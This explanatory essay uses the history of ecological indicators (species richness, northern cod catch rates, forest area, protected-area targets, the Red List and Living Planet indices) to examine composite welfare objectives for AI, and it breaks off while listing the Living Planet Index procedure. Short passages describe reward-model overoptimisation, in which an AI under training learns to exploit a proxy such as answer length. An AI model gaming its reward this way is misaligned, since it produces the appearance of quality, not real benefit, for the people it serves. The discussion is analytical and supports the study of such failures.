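# What failed ecological indicators teach about composite welfare objectives for AI

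## What is a composite index, and why compare ecology with AI?

A composite index is a single number that combines several measurements of something too broad to measure directly. Governments and international bodies use composite indices to compare countries on matters such as health, innovation and environmental quality. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched in 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income into a score between 0 and 1. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a count of more than 150 indices of human well-being and progress.

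An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge something they cannot measure directly. Life expectancy, for example, is an indicator of a population's health. The indicators that go into an index are its components. An indicator becomes a proxy when people use it in place of the real goal to make a decision or train a machine, and much of the trouble with indices comes from using indicators this way.

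Conservationists rely on proxies because no instrument can directly measure the condition of a forest. The most common measure of the state of biodiversity is species richness, the number of species recorded or estimated in an area, according to *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, 2025). Agencies also publish average population trends and ecosystem-health grades, and some let developers trade units of habitat. *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators* (Jones, Collen and colleagues, 2011) describes how a 2010 target under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on nature, led conservation professionals to work on global indicators.

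Researchers now propose judging AI systems, and in some versions training them, by combined scores of human flourishing or societal health. A score used in this way is a welfare objective. The comparison with ecology rests only on the fact that people in both fields reduce a many-sided good to one number and then act on it. They have to decide what to count, how much each part matters and whether plenty of one thing can make up for the loss of another. Once the number guides action, someone has a reason to push it up. Conservation agencies have decades of experience with these decisions, including some serious mistakes. It is unclear how much of that experience carries over to AI, since a machine may search for a higher score far harder than any ministry does, and people, unlike wetlands, can object to how they are scored.

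### Rescale, weight, combine

Years of life and dollars of income do not add up to anything, so the first step puts every component on a common scale. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote with the JRC. Among the nine methods it lists, a very common one is min-max rescaling:

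rescaled value = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through Benin's HDI for 2023. UNDP sets the bounds for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years. Benin's life expectancy was 60.8 years, so its health component is (60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20), or 0.628. For income, UNDP uses logarithms, reasoning that an extra dollar expands a rich person's capabilities less than a poor person's, and it caps income at $75,000 per person. Nine countries were above that cap in 2023, so further growth in their average incomes would not have raised their scores.

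The choice of bounds for each indicator affects how much of one is needed to offset a loss in another. JRC gives the example of two people, one with an income of 50,000 euros and a health score of 70, the other with 40,000 euros and a health score of 100. If income runs from 0 to 100,000 euros, health runs from 0 to 100, and the two are weighted equally, the healthier person scores 0.7 and the other 0.6. One point of health is then worth 1,000 euros. Halving the income ceiling reduces that to 500 euros, even though the weights haven't changed and nobody has asked either person what health is worth to them.

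Weighting is the second step. Weights "are essentially value judgements," in the OECD handbook's words, whichever statistical method produces them. Most indices give every component the same weight, which is also a judgement. Weights are harder to choose when components overlap. In one European index of business computing, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Weighting them equally might count one thing twice, or might properly count two stages of adopting technology, and the correlation alone can't settle which. People who set weights usually mean them to express importance, but in any formula that adds or multiplies components, the weights act as rates of exchange between them.

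The third step is to combine the components with an aggregation rule. Three simple ones cover most of the ground:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the components divided by their number.
- The geometric mean is the product of the components, with a root taken to match their number: a square root for two, a cube root for three.
- The minimum is the lowest component, and the rest do not count.

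The HDI uses two of these. Benin's education component, 0.396, is the arithmetic mean of 0.578 for the schooling children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling adults have had. UNDP lets a high score on one fully offset a low score on the other because many poor countries are eager to enrol every child but have adults who have had little schooling. UNDP then takes the geometric mean of health, education and income, the cube root of 0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550, which is 0.515. An arithmetic mean would have given 0.525.

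Some statisticians would publish the components side by side, as a dashboard, rather than combine them into a single figure, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. Their opponents answer that a single figure gets the attention of the press and so of politicians. JRC adds the more substantial point that a dashboard cannot show who is better off overall when one person is richer and the other healthier.

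### When a gain in one place cancels a loss in another

The rule hardly matters for Benin because its components are close together, but it matters a great deal when components are far apart. Two imaginary states, each scored from 0 to 100 on health, income and clean water, can illustrate this.

| State | Health | Income | Clean water | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
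| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 95 | 85 | 10 | 63.3 | 43.2 | 10 |

B is the better place by the arithmetic mean, but A is better by a wide margin when the same data are combined using the geometric mean or the minimum.

The three rules differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a gain in one component can cancel a loss in another. Suppose B's water score slips from 10 to 9. Under the arithmetic mean, one extra point of income offsets the loss. Under the geometric mean, income would have to rise from 85 to 94.4, because proportional changes matter and water has lost a tenth of its score. If water fell to 5, income would have to reach 170, which is off the scale. Under the minimum, no amount of income helps. The drawback of this strictness is that a state scoring 10 on everything ties with the original B, and improving B's health or income doesn't raise its index.

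The rule also changes what a government would want to work on. The OECD handbook compares a country scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one scoring 6 on all four components. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its weak components by one point, its geometric mean rises by 19 per cent, while a one-point gain raises the balanced country's by only 4 per cent. The geometric rule therefore gives the first country a strong reason to improve its weak components.

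UNDP switched the HDI from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010 for this sort of reason. The UN's *Calculating the Human Development Index*, the technical note to that year's edition, describes perfect substitution between dimensions as one of the most serious criticisms of the old formula. The switch lowered scores, most of all in countries with uneven development, but changed rankings only moderately. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* treats it as the revision that matters most for the trade-offs inside the index. The economist Martin Ravallion, whose work JRC cites, argued that the geometric mean, the logarithm of income and the equal weights together still imply ethically questionable trade-offs between health, income and education.

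A new example is the Nature Relationship Index, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduced this month for 152 countries and territories. Countries with low and very high human development have almost the same average score, 0.62 and 0.61. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) shows that the low group does better on shared landscapes and a climate-friendly economy, while the very high group does better on urban open space and conserved habitat. UNDP publishes this breakdown next to the averages. Anyone who saw only the averages would think the two groups were nearly the same.

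### Describing, setting targets, maximising

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. The mildest use is to describe. The OECD handbook refers to this use when it calls composite indicators a means of starting discussion and stirring public interest. If a descriptive score is somewhat wrong, some readers get a wrong impression.

Scores rarely remain purely descriptive for long. The Anthroecology Lab, which helped devise UNDP's new index, presents it in *The Nature Relationship Index (NRI)* as a way to "measure and motivate progress". Using a score to motivate people makes it a target, and they change what they do because of it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more and so awards marks for asking questions. The likely result is a lot of questions that get in the way of learning. In conservation,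 Pressey, Visconti and colleagues found in *The mismeasure of conservation* that negotiators framed international targets for protected areas overwhelmingly in measures that do not show decision-makers how much loss the protection prevents, and that risk drawing scarce money away from preventing it.

The third use is as the objective that a machine maximises. Training an AI system this way means repeatedly adjusting it to raise a score. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to grade the first one's outputs. This use differs from the others in its optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a person, institution or machine searches for ways to raise a score. A ministry might try a handful of policies in a parliamentary term, while a training run can try an enormous number of outputs. A minister who sees rivers dying while the index rises can also reconsider,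 but a training process has no equivalent check unless its designers build one in.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell had noticed much the same thing about social statistics. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In ecology, Adrian Newton applied it to the monitoring of global biodiversity loss in 2011. Klain and Chan (2011), in *Review in Faculty of 1000*, took from Newton's article the warning that people tend to manipulate any official indicator.

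Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy to values so unusual that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, intervening to raise the proxy breaks the link that made it informative. In the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals exploit someone's reliance on the proxy.

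The regressional variant occurs even when nobody games the proxy. If the proxy is the goal plus an independent random error, and the goal and the error follow bell curves of equal spread, then a region that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 5 points above average on the goal. Choosing that region is still better than choosing at random, but its score overstates how well it does on the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Extremal failures are worse because they can appear suddenly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that the problem appears only under hard optimisation, so tests under ordinary conditions give little warning.

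*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant from AI training. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The usual example of the adversarial variant is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

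El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. If very large gaps are not vanishingly rare, searching hard enough for the top score may mostly find cases with such gaps.

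Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that these effects matter more as more power is directed at the proxy, which is why they think the effects are especially critical for AI. They analyse a single measure for simplicity and expect several measures to behave similarly. When the search is for a higher score, a composite index is a single measure anyway.

### Three ways for an index to fail

Goodhart's law explains only some of the ways an index can fail, because it can also mislead people who never tried to raise its value. It helps to distinguish three kinds of failure, and states A and B can illustrate all of them.

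The index may measure the wrong things. If the worst problem in both states is violence, an index of health, income and clean water will miss it, however the three are combined. The OECD handbook warns that this can happen when builders leave out a dimension because it is hard to measure.

The arithmetic may distort the result. Here the components are the right ones and the data are reported honestly, yet the formula ranks B above A even though B's water is barely fit to drink. Adding components also assumes that the effect of each doesn't depend on the levels of the others, which is often untrue in nature. The handbook cites laboratory experiments in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together damaged plant growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects.

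Someone can also game the index. Officials in B could move their sampling points upstream and raise the water score from 10 to 40 without cleaning anything, which would raise the arithmetic mean from 63.3 to 73.3. With AI, this may happen without any engineer intending it. For example, training that rewards long answers produces long answers.

Gaming exploits the other two failures, because a search for a higher score will find a missing component or a generous rate of compensation. But the three failures need different remedies. A geometric mean would stop B's income from hiding its poor water score, but it would not account for the violence. It would also make moving the sampling points more tempting, because raising the water score from 10 to 40 would then raise B's overall score from 43.2 to 68.6.

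## Why did simple counts mislead the people managing nature?

The simplest way to score an ecosystem is to count something in it, such as species, hectares of trees or tonnes of fish per hour of trawling. Counting gives every unit equal weight, even though it seems to avoid the choices that go into a composite index because it needs no rescaling or aggregation rule. Much of the trouble with conservation's simple measures began with this equal weighting. A species count, for example, gives one point each to a dominant grass and an orchid that is dying out, and a catch rate treats an hour's fishing in 1978 as equal to an hour's fishing in 1990.

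### Ten species or twelve?

Species richness takes no account of how common each species is. If one grass smothers a meadow, richness stays the same until the last plant of some other species dies. Ecologists can put a figure on what richness leaves out by using Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill proposed in 1973:

Hill number of order q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_i is the share of all individuals that belong to species i, and Σ means summing over all species. The analyst chooses q, which controls how much the common species dominate the result. The result is a number of effective species, so a meadow with a Hill number of 5 is as diverse, for that q, as one with five equally common species.

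With q = 0, every share raised to the power 0 equals 1, so the formula counts the species. With q = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), in which each species counts in proportion to its share. With q = 2, the formula becomes 1 ÷ Σ p_i². That sum is the chance that two plants drawn at random belong to the same species (if the first is put back before the second draw), and rare species barely affect it.

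| Order | What it measures | Ten equally common species | Twelve species, one at 89% and eleven at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | Species richness | 10 | 12 |
| q = 1 | Species weighted by their share | 10 | about 1.8 |
| q = 2 | Mostly the dominant species | 10 | about 1.3 |

Suppose the two right-hand columns describe the same meadow ten years apart. A manager who measures species richness would report a 20 per cent gain. But the chance that two random plants belong to the same species has risen from 10 per cent to 79 per cent, and at q = 2 the meadow is only slightly more diverse than one with a single species.

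Rare species are easy to miss, so measured richness also depends on survey effort. A surveyor who examines 100 random plants in the later meadow can expect to find about 8 of its 12 species, while one who examines 300 can expect to find between 11 and 12. An agency that doubles its survey budget may therefore report a recovery that reflects only the extra surveying.

Hill numbers ignore which species are present. If ten equally common weeds replaced the ten equally common natives, every Hill number would stay at 10. No one can determine the right q from the data, because it depends on what they value. Someone who cares about rare orchids will want a low q, while someone who cares about hay will want a high one.

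### Level counts, changing species

Species are going extinct worldwide far faster than they would without people, but Vellend, Baeten and colleagues (2013) found that the average change in the number of plant species in local plots was indistinguishable from zero. Their paper, *Global meta-analysis reveals no net change in local-scale plant biodiversity over time*, combined 168 studies in which botanists had resurveyed the same plots after at least five years. The studies covered more than 16,000 plots, with a median size of 44 square metres. For each data set, they took the logarithm of the final number of species divided by the initial number, then divided by the number of decades between the surveys. The logarithm gives equal weight to proportional gains and losses, so a doubling counts as +0.69 and a halving as −0.69.

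Richness changed a great deal in some places, rising by more than 20 per cent in 15 per cent of the data sets and falling by more than 20 per cent in 8 per cent of them. Researchers linked warming to both gains and losses. Richness rose by between 24 and 119 per cent over three decades in the alpine tundra of Canada's Yukon, but fell by 70 to 75 per cent over nearly six decades in the Siskiyou mountains of Oregon.

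The result applies only to land that people had not converted outright. Vellend and colleagues left out forests that had become suburbs, where richness would have been a misleading measure. Plots of 100 square metres in the European forests they studied held 14 to 28 plant species, whereas a typical British garden of that size has almost 100. Judged by richness alone, clearing a wood to build houses with gardens would count as a large gain for plant life.

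Dornelas, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) reached a similar result with different data in *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss*. They analysed 100 series of repeated surveys of plants and animals on land and in the sea. They found no consistent fall in the number of species at a site, but the mix of species changed faster than chance would predict.

The number of species can stay the same in each place while the total across all places falls. Two meadows might have ten species each, with none in common, for a total of twenty. If each loses five native species and the same five weeds invade both, each meadow still has ten species, but the total drops to fifteen. The average of local changes therefore doesn't give the global change in species number, as it would for temperature.

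The findings set off a long argument, much of it about baselines, the starting states or assumed futures against which people measure gains and losses. Critics pointed out that a plot recovering from logging registers a gain even if it regains only part of what the loggers destroyed. They also objected that most of the plots were in Europe and North America. Defenders answered that leaving out recovering sites would also bias the results, and that a larger, updated data set showed no sign of the distortion critics described. They agreed that the plots were unevenly distributed and that data from neglected regions might change the answer. In the 2013 data, sites outside Europe and North America had, if anything, gained species slightly.

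Newer work makes the disagreement look less like a contradiction. In *The global human impact on biodiversity*, Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025) compared sites under human pressure with unaffected reference sites, using almost 98,000 sites from more than 2,000 publications. The affected sites had nearly a fifth fewer species on average, and a different mix of them. This comparison picks up damage done before anyone started counting, which a resurvey of an old plot will miss. On a smaller scale, *Drivers of Temporal Changes in Temperate Forest Plant Diversity* pools 39 resurveys of European forests, made 17 to 75 years after the original surveys, and reports that the causes of change differ between whole sites and spots within a site. A single average trend seems unlikely to settle the matter.

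For someone managing a nature reserve, the replacement of species matters more than the dispute over the average. *Biodiversity change is uncoupled from species richness trends* (Hillebrand, Blasius and colleagues, 2018) examines three long monitoring records from different ecosystems. In all three, other species replaced nearly every species over time, and these changes were unrelated to the trend in richness. The paper also warns that worsening conditions can temporarily raise richness if new species arrive before the residents die out. *Operational perspectives for biodiversity indicators* (Hillebrand, Dajka and colleagues, 2025) also discusses these delays. A species can persist in dwindling numbers for years after its habitat has become unsuitable, and surveyors will still count it as present. These delayed losses are called extinction debt, and richness does not reflect them until the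 species die out.

Managers care about species richness partly because they expect it to improve ecosystem function, meaning what an ecosystem does, such as producing biomass, cycling nutrients or pollinating plants. Good experiments support that expectation. Vellend and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly varied the number of species in small plots and found that richer mixtures grow more and take up more nutrients. In sown grassland or planted forest, where the manager chooses the species, a diverse mixture increases growth about as much as fertiliser does. But losing less than 20 per cent of the species makes almost no difference to function, and few of the resurveyed plots had lost more than that. Vellend and colleagues concluded that the experiments don't provide a general argument for conserving plants in the wild.

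They still accept that people are driving species extinct, and they expect changes in which species are present to affect function, but nobody knew how often those changes made it better or worse. So a species count, whether it changes or not, is weak evidence of whether a meadow still works as it did. Of the three kinds of failure, this is measuring the wrong thing, or too little of the right one, because richness leaves out which species are present and how abundant each one is. The people it misled made an honest mistake, and none of these studies describes anyone deliberately inflating a species count.

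### Northern cod

Cod had supported the coastal settlements of Newfoundland and Labrador for some four centuries when foreign trawlers arrived in large numbers in the 1950s and 1960s. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and had fallen to about 140,000 by 1978. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, cut the foreign quotas and set out to rebuild the stock. By the mid-1980s it aimed to let the fleet take about a fifth of the catchable fish each year, which it believed the stock could sustain. In 1992 the government closed the fishery because there were hardly any cod left. It let small inshore boats back in from 1998, then closed the fishery again in 2003.

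Taking a fifth of a stock requires knowing how large the stock is. Scientists worked this out backwards from the catch. They counted how many fish born in a given year the fleet had landed at each age, assumed a rate of natural deaths, and calculated how many fish there must have been. This works well only after the fish have died, so for the most recent year the scientists needed a separate indicator of stock size.

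They had two. Research ships trawled the area in regular surveys from 1978, and fishing companies supplied the commercial catch per unit of effort, roughly the tonnes of cod a trawler caught per hour. The case for using the commercial figure rests on a simple relation:

catch per unit of effort = catchability × stock size

Catchability is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort removes. If it is constant, the catch rate halves when the stock does. But if catchability doubles while the stock halves, the catch rate stays the same, and anyone relying on it will think the stock hasn't declined.

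Catchability off Newfoundland rose, partly because the boats got better. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy frankly describe the assessments they had worked on. The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The stock was growing too, but by 1990 they believed that a more efficient fleet explained some of the early increase, and they dropped the figures for 1978 to 1982.

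The behaviour of the fish and of the captains looking for them probably mattered as much. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* sorts research ships' tows by the weight of cod caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows that caught under 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. Cod were becoming scarce in most places, but a few dense concentrations remained, and the share of tows that caught over 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until it dropped to zero in 1992.

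A research ship following a survey plan will mostly sample empty water, but a commercial captain, who has a crew to pay, uses sonar and experience to find the 1.5 per cent where cod are dense. The offshore trawlers did much of their fishing in winter, when cod gather to spawn, which made dense patches even easier to find. A trawler could therefore keep catching cod at close to the old rate until shortly before they were gone.

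Inshore crews, by contrast, could not chase the cod. They set traps and gillnets near the coast in summer and waited for the fish to come. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, they reported that their catch rates fell by 40 per cent in traps and 75 per cent in gillnets over the twelve years before the closure. They were also leaving nets in the water for longer and using finer mesh, so the number of fish reaching the coast may have fallen even more steeply. These figures were also catch per unit of effort, but they came from fixed gear and correctly showed a decline. The assessments had no inshore index, however, and the panel that reviewed them in 1990 recommended creating one.

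### From the catch rate to the quota

According to Baird and colleagues, the official estimate of stock size drew on two sources, the trawlers' catch rate and a research survey, and the survey always gave the lower figure. Finding no reason to trust one source more than the other, the assessors usually settled on a figure about halfway between. In effect they had made a composite index with two equally weighted components, and the higher figure cancelled half of the bad news from the survey. They also had three statistical tests for choosing the best estimate, but these nearly always disagreed, so the assessors relied on judgement and did not always favour the same test from one year to the next.

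The 1987 assessment was the worst of them. The 1986 survey had brought up far more cod than any survey before it, more than breeding could explain. A reassuring explanation was that the ships might have missed many fish in 1984 and 1985, so that the leap in 1986 was partly a return to normal. The water near the sea bed in those two years had been the coldest since the surveys began, and catches of flatfish had dropped as well, though few people were fishing for them. The assessors put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, and their advice allowed a catch about a tenth larger than recent quotas. They attributed a slight fall in the commercial catch rate to chance, because it had also dipped in 1982.

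By early 1989, with two more years of data and a less subjective method, they could see that the 1986 survey was a fluke. Their estimate for the 1986 stock fell to about 60 per cent of the earlier figure. An error of that size leads directly to overfishing. If a government sets a quota to take 20 per cent of the stock, but the stock is only 60 per cent as large as it thinks, the fleet takes 33 per cent.

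*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), an outside panel's report to the fisheries minister, gave an even harsher figure. Fishing had killed cod at no less than double the intended rate since 1977. The stock still grew until 1984 because several good generations of young fish had come through, but poor ones followed. Harris wrote that "false data signals" had lulled the scientists, and that a strong attachment to the idea that the policy was working had kept them from heeding inshore fishermen's growing scepticism. Two years before the closure, the panel still saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

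Researchers disagree about how much reliance on catch rates contributed to the collapse. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-estimates the historical stock from the research surveys alone and compares the results with estimates that also use commercial data. The commercial data inflated the estimates in some years, but the study finds no evidence that the assumed relation between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This is a reason for caution about attributing the collapse simply to a bad indicator.

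The research data could mislead people too. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) argue that the cod moved south in the early 1990s, and that about 450,000 tonnes gathered there at four times the densities of the 1980s. Every index for the southern area rose, including the acoustic and trawl surveys, while the stock as a whole declined. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* disputes the shift and explains the pattern without it. In both accounts, fish were abundant in some places while the total fell, which is enough to make an index misleading if it depends on where the boats go.

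The 1989 quota also suggests that bad data were not the only problem. The corrected assessment implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year, but Canada set the quota at 235,000, which the assessors expected would keep the stock about the same size a year later. Canada had better information by then and still chose to keep fishing at nearly twice the rate its own policy called for. A better indicator would have helped only if the government had acted on it. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, recalls that the arguments over the cod's collapse and recovery raised troubling questions about political influence on the scientific advice.

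Measurement was still a problem, and it affected more than one stock. A 1993 review, *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic*, found that scientific assessments in the region had generally overestimated how much fish there was to catch, partly because of weaknesses in method that were shared by fisheries scientists elsewhere.

The cod case is a failure of the first kind, measuring the wrong thing, because the trawlers' catch rate tracked their success at finding fish better than it tracked the number of fish. Averaging it with the survey added an arithmetic error. Some data were dishonest or missing, including misreported catches and discarded fish, but there is no sign that anyone tried to deceive the assessors about the catch rate. The rate could mislead them without deception because captains' livings depended on keeping it up, so thousands of people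 were working hard to raise it for reasons unrelated to the assessment. This is Goodhart's law in its causal form.

### Forest area

A government that wants more forest can measure tree cover from satellite images, and it can raise the figure within a few years by paying people to plant. Jones and colleagues used the extent of forests as one of their four examples of well-developed global indicators. International forest statistics count timber plantations as forest, so a hectare of eucalyptus in rows makes up in full for a hectare of ancient woodland. Forest area has an aggregation rule after all. The rule is addition, with all the compensation that addition allows. (Wetland acreage invites the same swap.)

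From 1974 to 2012, Chile's Decree Law 701 paid landowners 75 per cent of the cost of planting trees. In *Impacts of Chilean forest subsidies on forest cover, carbon and biodiversity*, Heilmayr, Echeverría and Lambin (2020) modelled landowners' decisions about land use to estimate what would have happened without the payments. They found that the subsidies increased the area under trees but reduced the area of native forest. Chile's native forests hold more carbon and more species than its plantations, so the scheme probably reduced biodiversity, and it did not increase the amount of carbon stored.

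Lawmakers had foreseen this danger and barred landowners from using the subsidy on land that was already forest, but the authorities enforced the ban loosely and landowners replaced some native forest with plantations. This is the closest these cases come to documented gaming. Landowners who cleared native trees and collected money for planting new ones were exploiting the measure against its stated purpose. Others did nothing wrong, since they planted pines on bare land as the government had asked.

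In China the same thing happened with less rule-breaking. *Tree plantations displacing native forests* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combined satellite images of part of the southwest with interviews of local households. Tree cover grew by 32 per cent between 2000 and 2015, while native forest shrank by 6.6 per cent. All of the growth came from cropland that people had turned into plantations, many with only one kind of tree. The households mostly wanted a profit, with official encouragement, and some were copying their neighbours. A lack of labour or money was the main thing that kept them from clearing more native forest, and official safeguards had little to do with it.

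In both countries, the satellite data were accurate and total tree cover did increase. But the totals counted plantations and native forest equally, so new plantations could hide the loss of native forest, and governments paid or encouraged people to exploit this. Reporting the two areas separately would have exposed the problem. Giving plantations a weight of less than one would have reduced it, although someone would have had to defend the choice of weight. A rule that native forest may not shrink, whatever happens to the total, would have addressed it more directly, but only if enforced; Chile had a similar rule on paper.

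Hillebrand and colleagues use forest cover as an example when they warn against confusing what managers do with what happens to nature. They would class the hectares a government has planted or protected as a management indicator, which tracks whether the agency has carried out its plan. Such indicators are popular because they are clear and quick to respond, and officials can affect them directly. A diagnostic indicator, which tracks how living things are changing and why, is slower and costs far more to collect. Agencies with tight budgets drift towards management indicators and then use them in place of diagnostic ones, so even accurate figures can mislead them.

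### Protected land and the Red List

Protected areas are the largest example. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to protect 17 per cent of the land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. The agreement also called for these areas to be well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems. In *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, Barnes, Glew and colleagues found that governments had concentrated on the percentages. At least 40 per cent of countries had met the land target. Yet over the preceding decade, protected areas had become only slightly more representative of different ecosystems, no more than if governments had chosen the sites at random. Only 30 per cent of marine protected areas had the capacity for effective management. Barnes and colleagues compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds,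 without checking whether it has doctors or whether the patients live.

They trace the pattern to cost. A hectare of mountain that nobody wants counts as much towards the 17 per cent target as a hectare of lowland forest that farmers are about to clear, but is much cheaper to protect. A government trying to reach the target at the lowest price will choose the mountain, where protection prevents almost no loss. The target rewarded a preference that governments already had. Joppa and Pfaff had documented in 2009 that protected areas tend to lie in high and remote places.

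The coverage figure is mainly a case of measuring the wrong thing, since it records protected area, not the avoided losses that Pressey and colleagues want governments to measure. Some of what Barnes and colleagues describe looks like gaming, especially "paper parks", which exist in law but have too little money or staff to do anything. A minister who announces a park with no intention of funding it is gaming the target, unlike one who tries to fund it but fails to win the budget. The coverage statistics are the same in both cases, and Barnes and colleagues do not try to establish which is more common.

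As a remedy, they favour setting targets for outcomes, such as preventing extinctions, and they offer the Living Planet Index and the Red List Index as models. But the Living Planet Index, an average of population trends, has its own difficulties, and Adrian Newton had already used the Red List Index as his example when he warned about Goodhart's law in 2011.

The formula makes it possible to see where the temptation to game the index would lie. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) places each species it assesses in a category of extinction risk. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, explain that the usual version of the index gives each category a weight, from 0 for Least Concern through 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered and 4 for Critically Endangered to 5 for Extinct. Then:

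Red List Index = 1 − (sum of the weights of all species) ÷ (5 × number of species)

The index is 1 if every species is safe and 0 if every species is extinct. In a group of 100 species, moving one species by one category changes the index by 0.002, whichever category it started in. If a Critically Endangered frog dies out, an agency can offset the loss by improving a Near Threatened frog's prospects enough for it to count as Least Concern. That is likely to be far easier than saving the Critically Endangered frog, so an agency that wanted a better score for its money would put its effort there and let the rarest species die out.

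The index's designers knew that equal steps between categories misstate the risk of extinction. They also calculated a version weighted by each category's estimated chance of extinction, which is 0.5 for Critically Endangered and 0.0005 for Near Threatened. In that version, moving a species from Critically Endangered to Endangered counts 900 times as much as moving one from Near Threatened to Least Concern. A few species close to extinction then determine almost the whole result, and the index barely responds to the decline of common ones, so the designers mostly use equal steps.

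The index does have a safeguard against cosmetic improvements. Most changes of category happen because biologists have learned more about a species or revised its classification, so the index counts a change only if the species' real situation has improved or worsened. When new information shows that a species was always safer than people thought, the assessors also correct the earlier years, so the correction doesn't appear as an improvement. Finding more frogs would therefore not raise the index unless the assessors were persuaded that the frogs had recovered.

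The faults that Butchart and colleagues report in the index's history were honest errors of arithmetic. The original formula used the percentage change between assessments and worked well enough for birds. When the designers tried it on amphibians and tested it further, they found that an index that had fallen to zero could never change again, and that an index below zero rose with further deterioration, so they replaced the formula. Newton was concerned about what people might do once the index mattered more to them, but that concern is not evidence that they have done it.

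The index also responds slowly. Hillebrand and colleagues note that a deterioration in the Red List status of birds or mammals can take years or even decades to detect, and that successful conservation also takes a long time to register. A government may well be out of office before the index shows whether it helped or harmed a species, whereas creating a park increases the protected area immediately.

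## How can the averaging itself create a false trend?

The Living Planet Index is among the most widely quoted figures in conservation. The Zoological Society of London calculates it from records of wild mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, and the charity WWF publishes it every two years. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* gives an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. According to McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025) in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, the index began as a way to tell the public about trends in nature, and work to make it a policy tool started after 2002. Governments now use it to follow progress under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

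The Living Planet Index averages proportional changes in thousands of separate animal populations. It doesn't measure the number of animals lost or the share of species in decline. Journalists often misread its 73 per cent fall as meaning that 73 per cent of wild animals have gone, and Our World in Data's explanatory article *Living Planet Index* (2022) collects similar mistaken headlines about earlier editions. Ecologists have argued for years about how much of the fall comes from real declines and how much from the averaging.

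### From field counts to a single line

The index's keepers at the Zoological Society, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, in *Maximising time-series inclusion reduces geographic and taxonomic biases*, set out the full procedure in 2025. Simplified a little, it runs as follows:

1. The keepers collect every series they can find in which someone measured the same population, by the same method, in at least two years. The unit may be animals, breeding pairs, burrows or the weight of a catch. They leave out duplicates, non-native species and any single population that visibly shifts the overall result.
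2. Zero has no logarithm, so if a series contains a zero, they add 1 per cent of the series' mean to every value in it.
3. They fill in missing years. If a series has six or more records, they fit a smooth curve. If it has fewer, or the curve fits badly, they join the records with straight lines on a logarithmic scale.
4. For each year they calculate d = log₁₀(this year's size ÷ last year's size). They cap d at 1 and −1, so no population can grow or shrink more than tenfold in a year.
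5. They average d across the populations of each species, then across the species in each group, such as the birds of one region. They combine groups and regions using weights that reflect how many species live there, then average land, fresh water and sea equally.
6. They set the index to 1 in 1970 and multiply each year's value by 10 to the power of the next year's average d.

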